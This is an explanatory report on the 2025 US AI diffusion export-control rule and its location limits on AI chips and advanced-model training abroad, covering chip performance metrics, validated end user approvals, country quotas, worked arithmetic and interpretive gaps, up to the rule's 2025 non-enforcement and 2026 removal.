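# Where American companies could put AI computing power: the location limits of the 2025 AI diffusion rule, their withdrawal and what followed

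## How export controls came to govern the location of AI data centers

The US Department of Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule covered exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI models, and of the most advanced models themselves. Under it, an American company that wanted a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere in the world would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside a list of close allies. No company ever had to meet those limits. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed most of it from the regulations on November 19, 2026.

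The United States can use export law to control the chips that go into a data center in Abu Dhabi or Warsaw, even though it cannot license the building. It has this power because most of the chips that train leading AI models are American designs, and a company that ships them abroad is exporting them even if it ships them to itself.

### Licenses and the measurement of chips

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a given destination or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licenses for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most goods leave the country without a license. Whether an item needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

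The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending a server from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", handing it over within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer", and either may need permission. BIS also claims authority over many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Without that claim, the chip controls would have little effect, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading AI chips, and they can be shipped from Taiwan to the Persian Gulf without entering the United States.

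Exports that require a license can still be approved. For each license requirement, BIS publishes a review policy under which officials presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. There are also license exceptions, which let anyone who meets their conditions export without applying for a license. This is how the diffusion rule could require a license for every country in the world while leaving trade with some of them almost untouched.

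To know which requirement applies, an exporter looks up the item's code on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090. A chip's place under these codes depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the operation in bits

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. According to a 2023 guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the speed used is the chip's speed on dense matrices, grids of numbers in which it processes every entry. (Chipmakers often advertise a figure twice as high, which holds only when the chip can skip zeros.) If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest product of speed and bit length counts, according to the same guide.

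Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is nearly the same. The TPP of an order is the total for all its chips, so 1,000 H100s have a TPP of about 15.8 million. BIS could later use TPP to set quotas for whole companies and countries, whatever mix of chips they bought.

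The most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters, and it roughly indicates how modern the chip is. CSET guesses that officials added the lower threshold because they worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in greater numbers and train large models on them. Without the density requirement, the lower threshold would also have covered old data center chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control.

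### From China to third countries, 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed the first of these controls, which required a license to send advanced AI chips, and certain machines for making them, to China. BIS said it expected China to use AI trained on such chips in weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The chip controls covered only China and Macau, so they did not apply to an American company equipping a data center in Riyadh or Frankfurt.

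Within a year the controls had two visible weaknesses. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, and Nvidia legally designed versions for the Chinese market that stayed below it. A Chinese company could also buy chips through a subsidiary in a country the controls did not cover.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on October 17 and in force from November 17, dealt with both. It dropped the data-exchange test and introduced performance density. It also extended the license requirement for the most advanced chips to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. These countries came from three lists in the export regulations: Country Group D:1 (countries under control for national security reasons), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including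 China). A company now needed a license for these chips anywhere in the world if it or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train their models. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters in this way.

CSET gave examples of how the two tests combined. An H100 going to a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, needed a license, which officials would probably grant. The same chip going to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba needed a license that they would probably refuse. Officials would decide case by case whether to license a sale to a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company. A German company buying the same chip for use in Germany needed no license.

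Like OVHcloud, an American cloud company in Saudi Arabia had to apply for a license, which it would probably receive. So the October 2023 rule, though BIS aimed it at China, was the first to make licensing a factor in where American companies built AI data centers across a large part of the world. Much of the world was still open, including Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and Poland, which were on none of the three lists. These country lists have outlasted the diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule restored them and added five countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

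In 2023, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent time on them from cloud providers, including American ones. BIS returned to this gap in the diffusion rule and again in 2026.

BIS soon offered an alternative to licensing for the 43 countries. Its long-running "validated end user" program let companies approved in advance receive controlled items without a separate license for each shipment, but it covered only China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register on October 2, 2024, opened the program to data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a arms embargo.

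To get approval, an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law or a similar constraint prevented it, and any business ties to organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. It also had to describe how it guarded each site, which employees could reach the machines, how it logged and monitored activity, who supplied its equipment and network, and how much computing power its various uses required. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then reviewed the application. They also considered whether the host country's government had assured Washington that the technology would be safe there, so a company needed its host government to negotiate as well.

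After approval, BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the text of the regulation as it stood that November, required a report every six months on the chips in stock, how the data center used them, who its customers were, and what they did with the computing power. American officials could inspect records on site. Each approval covered one country and named facilities, and BIS could suspend or revoke it. BIS could also attach conditions, such as a ban on selling computing power above a set threshold to entities of concern.

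These conditions concerned security and customers. The 2024 scheme did not require a company to keep any particular share of its computing power at home; that requirement came three months later.

### The diffusion rule in outline

The earlier controls were based on the view that even a few advanced chips could do harm in the wrong hands. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a concern about chip clusters large enough to train the most advanced models in places where theft or diversion was a risk. In BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States or with close allies. BIS placed no new restriction on using models remotely through apps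 or programming interfaces, so a customer in Nairobi could still query a model running in Virginia.

Under the AI diffusion rule, exporters would need a license to send a chip in category 3A090.a to any user in any country, or to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and are enough to copy it). BIS then eased the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

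The diffusion rule eased the license requirement most for a list of allies that included the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS said that it had chosen places whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies would use AI in ways that served common security interests. A new license exception let companies there receive chips after certifying, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to companies from outside the list for training the most advanced models. The exception also depended on where a company was headquartered, so the Irish subsidiary of a Singaporean company could not use it.

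BIS left its strict chip rules unchanged for the arms-embargoed countries, a group of about two dozen that includes China (which includes Hong Kong for this purpose), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS treats Macau the same way. Applications to send advanced data center chips to these places continued to face a presumption of denial.

Most countries fell in between, and the rule changed the most for them. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), noted that this group was mixed, with members of NATO and the European Union, Israel and Singapore alongside countries that American officials usually regard as likely routes for evasion. In the firm's reading, Washington did not think these governments had yet adopted the kind of controls on chips and computing power that the allies had. Countries such as Poland and Singapore lost standing,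 since ordinary buyers there had needed no license under the 2023 rules.

A buyer in one of these countries could order chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Above that, BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country had used up a national quota. Companies could use the 2024 approval scheme for larger projects, and BIS now split that scheme in two. A "national" validated end user could build in one named country up to a fixed quota. A "universal" validated end user could build almost anywhere with one approval, subject to the limits on where it put its computing power. Only companies headquartered in countries on the allied list could get universal status. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for a location requirement of this kind.

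BIS issued these provisions as an interim final rule, which can take effect while the public is still commenting on it. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and approved data centers had until January 15, 2026 to meet some of the security requirements. The four months before exporters had to comply were meant to give companies time to study the rule and respond to it, and they also meant that compliance would begin well into a new president's term.

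### Timeline

- October 7, 2022: BIS requires licenses for sending advanced AI chips to China.
- October 17, 2023: BIS extends the requirement to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere.
- October 2, 2024: BIS opens its advance-approval program to foreign data centers.
- January 13, 2025: The diffusion rule takes effect, with compliance due from May 15.
- May 13, 2025: The Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule.
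- November 19, 2026: BIS removes most of the rule and sets new limits on remote access to chips.

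## How much computing power a company could place in each country

A universal validated end user (UVEU) could build data centers anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, within limits that BIS set in paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations:

| Place | Largest share of the company's AI computing power | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | UVEUs with US headquarters |
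| All countries outside the allied list | 25% | All UVEUs |
| Any one country outside the allied list | 7% | All UVEUs |

An American company had to stay within all three limits at once. Its chips in Brazil counted toward all three, while its chips in Japan counted only toward the 50% limit. No ally had its own cap, so the company could have put half of its computing power in Norway. Outside the allied countries, it needed at least four countries to use the whole 25%, because three at 7% each would have held only 21%.

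A Japanese or French company had to keep 75% of its computing power in countries on the allied list, but none of it had to be in the company's own country. All of that 75% could have been in the United States.

The shares, including the duty to keep half of a company's computing power at home, applied only to companies that took universal status, the single approval to build outside allied countries. An American company that built only in allied countries did not need that status. Under the license exception that BIS created for allies, such a company could send its own foreign data centers any number of chips after a one-time certification, so it could have put 80% of its computing power in Japan. The exporter had to file the certification with BIS only if the company was receiving 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

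### Which chips counted

To find its share in a country, a company divided one sum of TPP by another:

share in a country = TPP of its controlled chips there ÷ TPP of all its controlled chips worldwide

Both sums included only chips that met the 3A090.a performance threshold, whether they were Nvidia's or a cloud company's in-house designs. A company therefore could not enlarge its total by keeping a stock of older, weaker processors at home. BIS counted the chips that the company owned together with those of its parents and subsidiaries.

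The test was ownership, and AI developers often rent. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and rents another 900,000 from a cloud company, and both companies have universal status. Only the 100,000 count toward the developer's total, so it can install no more than 7,000 of its own chips in any one country outside the allied list. The other 900,000 belong to the cloud company's total, and raise the cloud company's allowance by 63,000 in each such country. If the developer then rents 70,000 chips in Brazil, they use up the cloud company's share for Brazil and none of the developer's. (A separate ban covered training the most advanced closed models there.)

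BIS did not address leases or joint ventures in paragraph 6. As the paragraph was worded, a company that leased its chips from an unrelated finance company could not have counted them in its total, so it could have placed less computing power abroad.

In some data centers, one company owns the chips and another runs them. BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the regulations that contains the approval scheme, required both companies to hold universal status. The chips still counted toward the owner's total, so the owner could not avoid the limits by having a contractor run them.

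### The arithmetic of a large fleet

Suppose that an American company with universal status owns chips with the combined computing power of 1,000,000 H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP. It may own any mix of chips; a million "H100-equivalents" is only another way of writing the TPP total. The limits then allow:

- in the United States, at least 500,000;
- in all foreign countries together, at most 500,000;
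- in all countries outside the allied list together, at most 250,000;
- in any one of those countries, at most 70,000.

The company could use every limit in full by placing 500,000 chips in the United States, a combined 250,000 in Japan and Norway, 70,000 each in Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates, and 40,000 in Poland. It could then move chips from Japan to Norway, or from any other country to the United States. But moving chips from Poland to Brazil would break the 7% limit, from Norway to Poland the 25% limit, and from the United States to Japan the 50% limit.

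A company that wanted one large campus would run the calculation the other way. Let S be the computing power it wants in a single country outside the allied list, and F the computing power of its whole fleet, including that campus. The 7% limit requires

S ≤ 0.07 × F, which means F ≥ S ÷ 0.07, or about 14.3 × S.

A campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need a total fleet of about 1.43 million. Companies usually give the size of a data center in electric power, and the same ratio applies to power if the whole fleet uses similar chips. A 1-gigawatt campus would need about 13.3 gigawatts elsewhere, for a total fleet of about 14.3 gigawatts. At least 7.1 gigawatts of the fleet would have to be in the United States.

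The ratio changes if the chips differ, because BIS counted TPP, not watts. If the chips on the campus deliver k times as much TPP per watt as the rest of the fleet, each gigawatt there needs 13.3 × k gigawatts elsewhere. For example, if the campus chips are twice as efficient, each gigawatt needs about 26.6 gigawatts of older equipment elsewhere. Conversely, a company that sent its older chips abroad and installed the newest at home could run more megawatts in a given country within the same 7%.

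For a company with sites in several countries, three numbers matter:

- C, the most computing power it wants in any one country outside the allied list;
- N, the total it wants outside the allied list;
- A, the total it wants outside the United States.

Suppose an American company wants at most C of computing power in any one country outside the allied list, N in all such countries combined, and A in all foreign countries. Its total fleet must be at least as large as the largest of C ÷ 0.07, N ÷ 0.25 and A ÷ 0.5. If it wants 100,000 H100-equivalents in each of five countries outside the allied list and another 200,000 in allied countries, the three results are about 1.43 million, 2 million and 1.4 million. It therefore needs a fleet of at least 2 million, set by the 25% limit. If a company's only foreign campus is outside the allied list, the 7% limit always sets the minimum.

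New chips also increase the total. A company with one million H100-equivalents, all in allied countries, could have added about 75,000 in Brazil, or 7% of the resulting 1,075,000. After that, each further chip in Brazil would have required adding 13.3 equivalent chips elsewhere.

The total can also shrink. If a company has 70,000 of its million H100-equivalents in Brazil and then retires 100,000 at home, Brazil's share rises from 7% to 7.8% even though the company has added nothing there. BIS wrote that a company could not "transfer or install" more than its allowed share, so it is unclear whether this company would have broken the rule.

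### Approval, notices and reports

The owner of the chips applied for universal status. BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", and not to add conditions beyond those in Supplement No. 10 when it granted the original approval. The supplement was already demanding. BIS required approved companies to:

- meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year;
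- build server areas without windows, and have either guards on patrol around the clock or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time;
- end any dependence on advanced AI chips and networking equipment made by companies from China and the other arms-embargoed countries;
- have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, as the export regulations define them;
- tell the US government about joint ventures with companies from the arms-embargoed countries, and about most investments by them.

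These conditions applied equally to companies that BIS approved for a single country.

A company with universal status did not have to apply again for each new site, but it had to write to BIS 180 days before any chips went to a data center in a new location. The notice had to include the address, so that BIS could add the site to its public list of approved users. (The company could ask BIS to print a corporate address instead.) Under Supplement No. 10, the company also had to give 60 days' notice of any move of chips from one country to another under its approval, and of any planned construction or installation in a country it had not named before. BIS could require a license for such moves or set extra conditions for entering the country. If the host government or Washington ended an agreement between them on the technology, BIS could also withdraw the company's permission to operate in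 that country.

BIS required two sets of reports. Every February 1 and August 1, the company had to account for its chips at each facility, including the chips of its parents and subsidiaries. It had to break down the group's total computing power, including chips in transit to a site as well as those in use, and report how many chips the group had lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. Every January 15 and July 15, under the main text of BIS's rule, the company also had to list the equipment it had received under the approval and when it arrived.

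BIS measured the share covered by the 50% limit on the February and August dates. As worded, the rule would have let a company exceed 50% for a few months between them, for example if it opened a foreign campus in March and an American one in July. BIS gave no measuring date for the 25% and 7% limits.

A company had to report any breach of the conditions to BIS and keep its records for five years. After a breach, BIS could revoke the company's status in one country or worldwide, refuse it chip allocations or export licenses, and seek other penalties under American law. The supplement has no scale of fines for exceeding a share and no grace period for correcting the excess. For a company with data centers in many countries, losing worldwide approval would probably have been the most serious threat, because it would then have needed other permission for every further shipment outside the allied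 list.

The approvals became available in January 2025, ahead of the compliance date. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS question-and-answer page, says the early start was meant for companies that could move quickly. It is unclear whether any company received universal status before BIS stopped enforcing the rule that May.

### Fixed quotas for companies approved in one country

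A national validated end user, or NVEU, needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its quota in each country did not depend on how much computing power it had elsewhere. The first two columns below show how the quota rose over time, and the third converts it into H100s. The last column shows how large a UVEU's total fleet would have had to be for 7% of it, the most it could place in one country, to equal the NVEU quota.

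| Period | NVEU quota per country (million TPP) | About how many H100s | Fleet whose 7% share equals the quota (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 0.57 million |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 0.86 million |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 1.14 million |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 1.43 million |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 1.72 million |
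| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 2.43 million |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 3.15 million |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 3.86 million |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 4.58 million |

The quotas limited what a company could have installed at one time, so it could replace chips that failed or that it sold. BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. That lag implies that BIS expected such clusters to contain about 320,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026. BIS planned to review the quotas every year with the State, Energy and Defense departments, and set none beyond 2027.

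Each company had its own quota, and BIS did not limit how many companies it could approve in a country. If BIS had approved ten companies in Malaysia, each could have had about 320,000 H100s there in 2027, or about 3.2 million in total.

An American company could also have applied for national status, which BIS opened, "with certain limitations", to companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. That status would have exempted it from the share limits and, for most fleet sizes in the table, let it place more computing power in a country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates as a UVEU. As an NVEU, it could have placed 80,000 there by the third quarter of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027.

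The drawback of national validated end user (NVEU) status was more negotiation. According to BIS, an applicant could face further requirements depending on the risks of the country where it wanted to build, and the U.S. government might first seek assurances from that country's government. An applicant from outside the allied list also needed an arrangement between its own government and the United States. NVEUs had to list their current customers in their January and July reports, while universal validated end users (UVEUs) did not.

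A company could not have combined the two approvals to get around the share limits. Paragraph 6 covers all the controlled chips a UVEU owns, whatever permission it used to ship them, so chips shipped under a national approval would still have counted toward its 7% limit.

Universal status offered the largest companies more because it set no absolute limit. A company with 10 million H100-equivalents could have put 700,000 in one country outside the allied list, more than twice the NVEU quota for 2027. The percentage limits kept most of a company's computing power in the United States and allied countries, but did not by themselves prevent very large clusters elsewhere.

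### Country quotas and ordinary licenses

Companies with neither status shared a quota for each country, which BIS's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* set at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, estimated that this equaled about 50,000 high-end chips. India and Malta had the same quota. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward it.

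Once a country's quota ran out, officials would deny license applications. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of each country's quota it had licensed. Each applicant had to attach a purchase order or firm contract for the actual quantity, though the order or contract could be conditional on getting the license. A license normally lasted one year. These terms suited a single order better than a campus that a company meant to fill over several years.

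A government could get up to double its country's quota, or about 100,000 high-end chips, by assuring Washington that it would protect the technology. A company that wanted to exceed the quota could start this process by including contact details for the relevant foreign officials in its license application. BIS would then add the country to a list in the regulations. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740—Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025) listed no countries in February 2025. A copy on a trade website, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740—Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025), still listed none on July 28, by which time BIS had stopped enforcing the rule.

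An American company without validated status could also have relied on ordinary licenses, and the 50%, 25% and 7% shares would not have applied to it. Whether the country quotas would have applied is less clear. BIS told officials to presume approval for any company headquartered in a country on the allied list, and mentioned no quota in that provision. The next provision applied the quota to shipments to any country outside the list, with denial once the quota was used up. A shipment to an American company's data center in Brazil fell under both provisions.

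BIS's explanations of the rule suggest different answers about whether Brazil's quota applied to the American company. In the introduction to the rule, BIS described the quota as one for buyers from outside the allied list, which suggests that officials could have kept approving the company's shipments after the quota ran out. In its questions and answers, BIS wrote that any computing power it licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's quota. On that reading, the American company would at least have used up quota that Brazilian companies needed.

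### Small orders and chips outside the quotas

Under the exception for small orders, each buyer could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and those chips did not count toward the quotas. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* treated the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a corporate group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Companies with parents from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries could not use the exception.

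The buyer had to certify that it had not yet reached the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, which ruled out sales through distributors.

BIS also let private companies receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage without drawing on a country quota, as long as they did not train AI models on them. This exception was meant to avoid disrupting the supply chain, in which unfinished chips and servers often cross several borders. Chips below the 3A090.a threshold did not count toward the quotas either. *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the example of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip than the H100.

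The table shows what each kind of shipment to a country outside the allied list counted against.

| Shipment | What it counted against |
|---|---|
| Licensed chips for a company with neither status | The country quota |
| Chips for an NVEU under its national approval | That company's own quota in the country |
| Chips for a UVEU under its universal approval | That company's shares |
| Small orders under the exception | Neither the country quota nor an NVEU quota |
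| Chips for development, manufacturing or storage under the exception | No country quota |
| Chips below the 3A090.a threshold | Nothing |

Small orders did not count against a country's quota because BIS tracked the quota by adding up the chips it had licensed, and small orders needed no license. The Indian defense research institute MP-IDSA reached the same conclusion in *Computational Resource Control*, and also found that small orders did not count against the quotas of validated companies. Under this exception, thirty unrelated buyers in one country could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a single year, slightly more than the country's quota for all three years.

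## Limits on training and storing advanced models abroad

The shares and quotas limited how many chips a company could place in a country. In paragraphs 7 and 8 of Supplement No. 10, BIS also limited what companies could do with those chips. Both paragraphs applied to universal and national validated end users.

Under paragraph 7, a validated company needed BIS's permission to train one of the most advanced closed models, "in whole or in part", anywhere outside the allied list. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside the list. BIS included no criteria for granting that permission. A validated company could do the following without it:

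- fine-tune one of these models, which means training a finished model further to adapt it, with up to 25% of the operations that went into the original training;
- give customers access to a model through a programming interface;
- rent out computing power for running models.

BIS added that it would prohibit interface access and rentals for running models only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States.

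An American company with universal status could therefore train a model in Virginia or Norway and run it for customers from its data center in Brazil. It could not train the model in Brazil, even if its chips there were within the 7% limit.

### Which models BIS controlled

Paragraph 7 covers models in ECCN 4E091, a category BIS created for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. BIS counted the operations used in pre-training, when a model first learns from a large body of data, and in all later training, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

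In a worked example, BIS showed how to estimate the total for a simple model. Each piece of training data takes two operations per weight to pass through the model and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. This gives

training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

In a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is a word or part of one. By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

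BIS used operations because it considered them a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It chose 10^26 because the weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation, above 10^26, to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

BIS did not control weights that a developer had published, and said it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted closed models built from published ones, unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That figure is from the regulation; BIS's introduction to the rule has 2 × 10^25. The allowance would apparently have risen with the main threshold.

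A further exclusion could raise the threshold. BIS did not control a closed model if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. The comparison assumed the most efficient published training methods and measured capability by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the result as a scale that floats upward. If someone published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, BIS would not control closed models trained with fewer operations than that. BIS specified that this number should not fall when algorithms improved.

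As worded, though, the exclusion might not have helped developers much if published models improved while needing less computing power to train. Suppose a published model equals the best closed ones, and published methods can match it with 5 × 10^25 operations. The threshold would stay at 10^26, and BIS would still control closed models above it, even those no better than a model anyone could download. BIS seems to have intended otherwise, since it wrote in its introduction that it would exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

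To find out whether the exclusion applied, a developer could rely on BIS guidance or on any technical opinion published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model.

A small model could also fall under the control if it was trained on data generated by a large one, as developers often do. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, BIS also counted the operations that produced the data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it. Suppose a company wanted to train a model in Brazil with 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished data from its own closed model, which had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The new model would have counted as taking more than 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so the company would have needed BIS's permission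 even though the training run itself used only a tenth of the threshold.

### How long a permitted cluster would have needed

The limits on chips left room for large training runs. The time that a cluster needs to reach the threshold is

time in seconds = 10^26 ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At an assumed utilization of 40%, which is not a figure from the rule, 50,000 H100s perform about 1.98 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. They would take 78 days at 30% utilization and 47 days at 50%.

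| Number of H100s | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | One buyer's yearly allowance of small orders | 4.7 years |
| 40,000 | NVEU quota, first quarter of 2025 | 73 days |
| 50,000 | Country quota, 2025 through 2027 | 58 days |
| 70,000 | 7% of a UVEU's fleet of one million | 42 days |
| 320,000 | NVEU quota, 2027 | 9 days |

BIS expected the country quotas to let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But a single company that received a country's whole quota could have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold in two months. Validated companies could have trained one with the chips that BIS allowed them from the start. The shares and quotas would have limited the size of their clusters, and so how fast they could train such a model, but only paragraph 7 prohibited training it.

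Paragraph 7 did not apply to companies that bought chips under ordinary licenses. BIS could have written a similar condition into each license, but the rule did not require it to. The control on weights would not have closed this gap either. A company needed a license to send the weights to another country or hand them to someone else in the same country, but training a model and keeping it in one's own data center does not appear to be an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If this reading is right, an American company without validated status that had 50,000 H100s in Brazil under ordinary licenses could have trained a covered model there unless its licenses forbade it.

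The largest training runs were also likely to outgrow the threshold. BIS seems to have expected developers to need a cluster of 320,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, which would perform about 6.4 × 10^26 operations in 58 days. Unless developers published much larger models, paragraph 7 would soon have covered many runs well below the frontier.

### Whom the training ban bound

Paragraph 7 covers a validated company and its parents and subsidiaries. The owner and the operator of the chips both needed validated status, so both had to obey the ban. A validated developer had to obey it wherever it trained. The ban would also have covered training on chips that the developer rented from a local company, because the paragraph is not limited to chips that arrived under the approval.

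The rule is less clear about an American laboratory without validated status renting chips in Brazil from a validated cloud company, because BIS did not state which of them would be training the model. But paragraph 7 refers to a company that trains a model "as Infrastructure-as-a-Service" for someone else, which makes sense only if renting out the chips counts as training. BIS also described a provider as "training an advanced AI model for a customer" when it explained its guidance for cloud providers. The cloud company would therefore probably have broken the rule by hosting the run. The laboratory would not have broken it, but no validated company would have been free to host its run.

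The rule could also be read the opposite way. BIS mentioned rented computing power only in connection with customers headquartered outside the allied list, which could imply that renting to an American laboratory was allowed anywhere. That reading would have let two American cloud companies rent their chips in Brazil to each other's unvalidated customers and train whatever models those customers wanted, which BIS is unlikely to have intended.

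The ban on renting to companies from outside the allied list applied wherever the chips were. A validated American cloud company would have needed permission to rent chips in Virginia to a Singaporean developer for a covered run. In this paragraph of the rule, BIS mentioned only the customer's own headquarters, although elsewhere it usually included the headquarters of the ultimate parent. So it is uncertain whether the Singaporean developer could have rented the same chips through an American subsidiary.

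The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate before proceeding, for cloud companies without validated status. If such a company helped train a covered model for a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the allied list, BIS saw a substantial risk that someone would export the weights without a license. The cloud company was to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for any license needed or tell the customer to do so. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the new category for weights gave BIS a way to extend its controls to rented computing power. A later BIS policy statement addressed training for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, including knowing support for it by any "U.S. person".

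Compliance would have been hard to check from outside. The twice-yearly reports listed chips but not the models trained on them. BIS relied on validated companies to monitor themselves, keep logs of how customers used their systems and report breaches. A cloud company could have estimated the number of operations in a training run from the number of chips used and the days it took, but it could not easily have known whether the customer was also training the same model elsewhere or using data from a larger model.

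### Runs spread over several sites

Developers can split one training run among distant data centers. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described a DeepMind method that made such training use network bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently. Without the words "in part", a company might have argued that no single site had trained a covered model. A UVEU with one million H100-equivalents could have spread 250,000 of them over Brazil, India, the United Arab Emirates and Poland within the share limits. If it could link them at 40% utilization, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

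The threshold of 10^26 operations applied to a model's total training, and the ban covered any part of that training. A run above the threshold with 95% of its operations in Virginia and 5% in Brazil would therefore have needed permission. A company could have run small experiments in Brazil and used the lessons in a larger run at home, provided each experiment produced a separate model below the threshold.

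The wording is harder to apply when a company trains a model at one site and then another. Suppose a company trains a model in Brazil with 9 × 10^25 operations, then sends the unfinished model to Virginia and continues training it past 10^26 there. The model is below the threshold while it is in Brazil, but part of the training of a covered model has taken place there. If the company had planned this from the start, BIS could probably have treated it as a breach. BIS noted that developers set a "compute budget" before training begins, so it could have asked for the plan. If the company decided only later to continue training, it is unclear whether the earlier work in Brazil would have become a breach.

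### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The 25% allowance for fine-tuning was large. A developer that had trained a model at home with 2 × 10^26 operations could have added up to 5 × 10^25 more in Brazil. BIS did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning would count together toward the limit.

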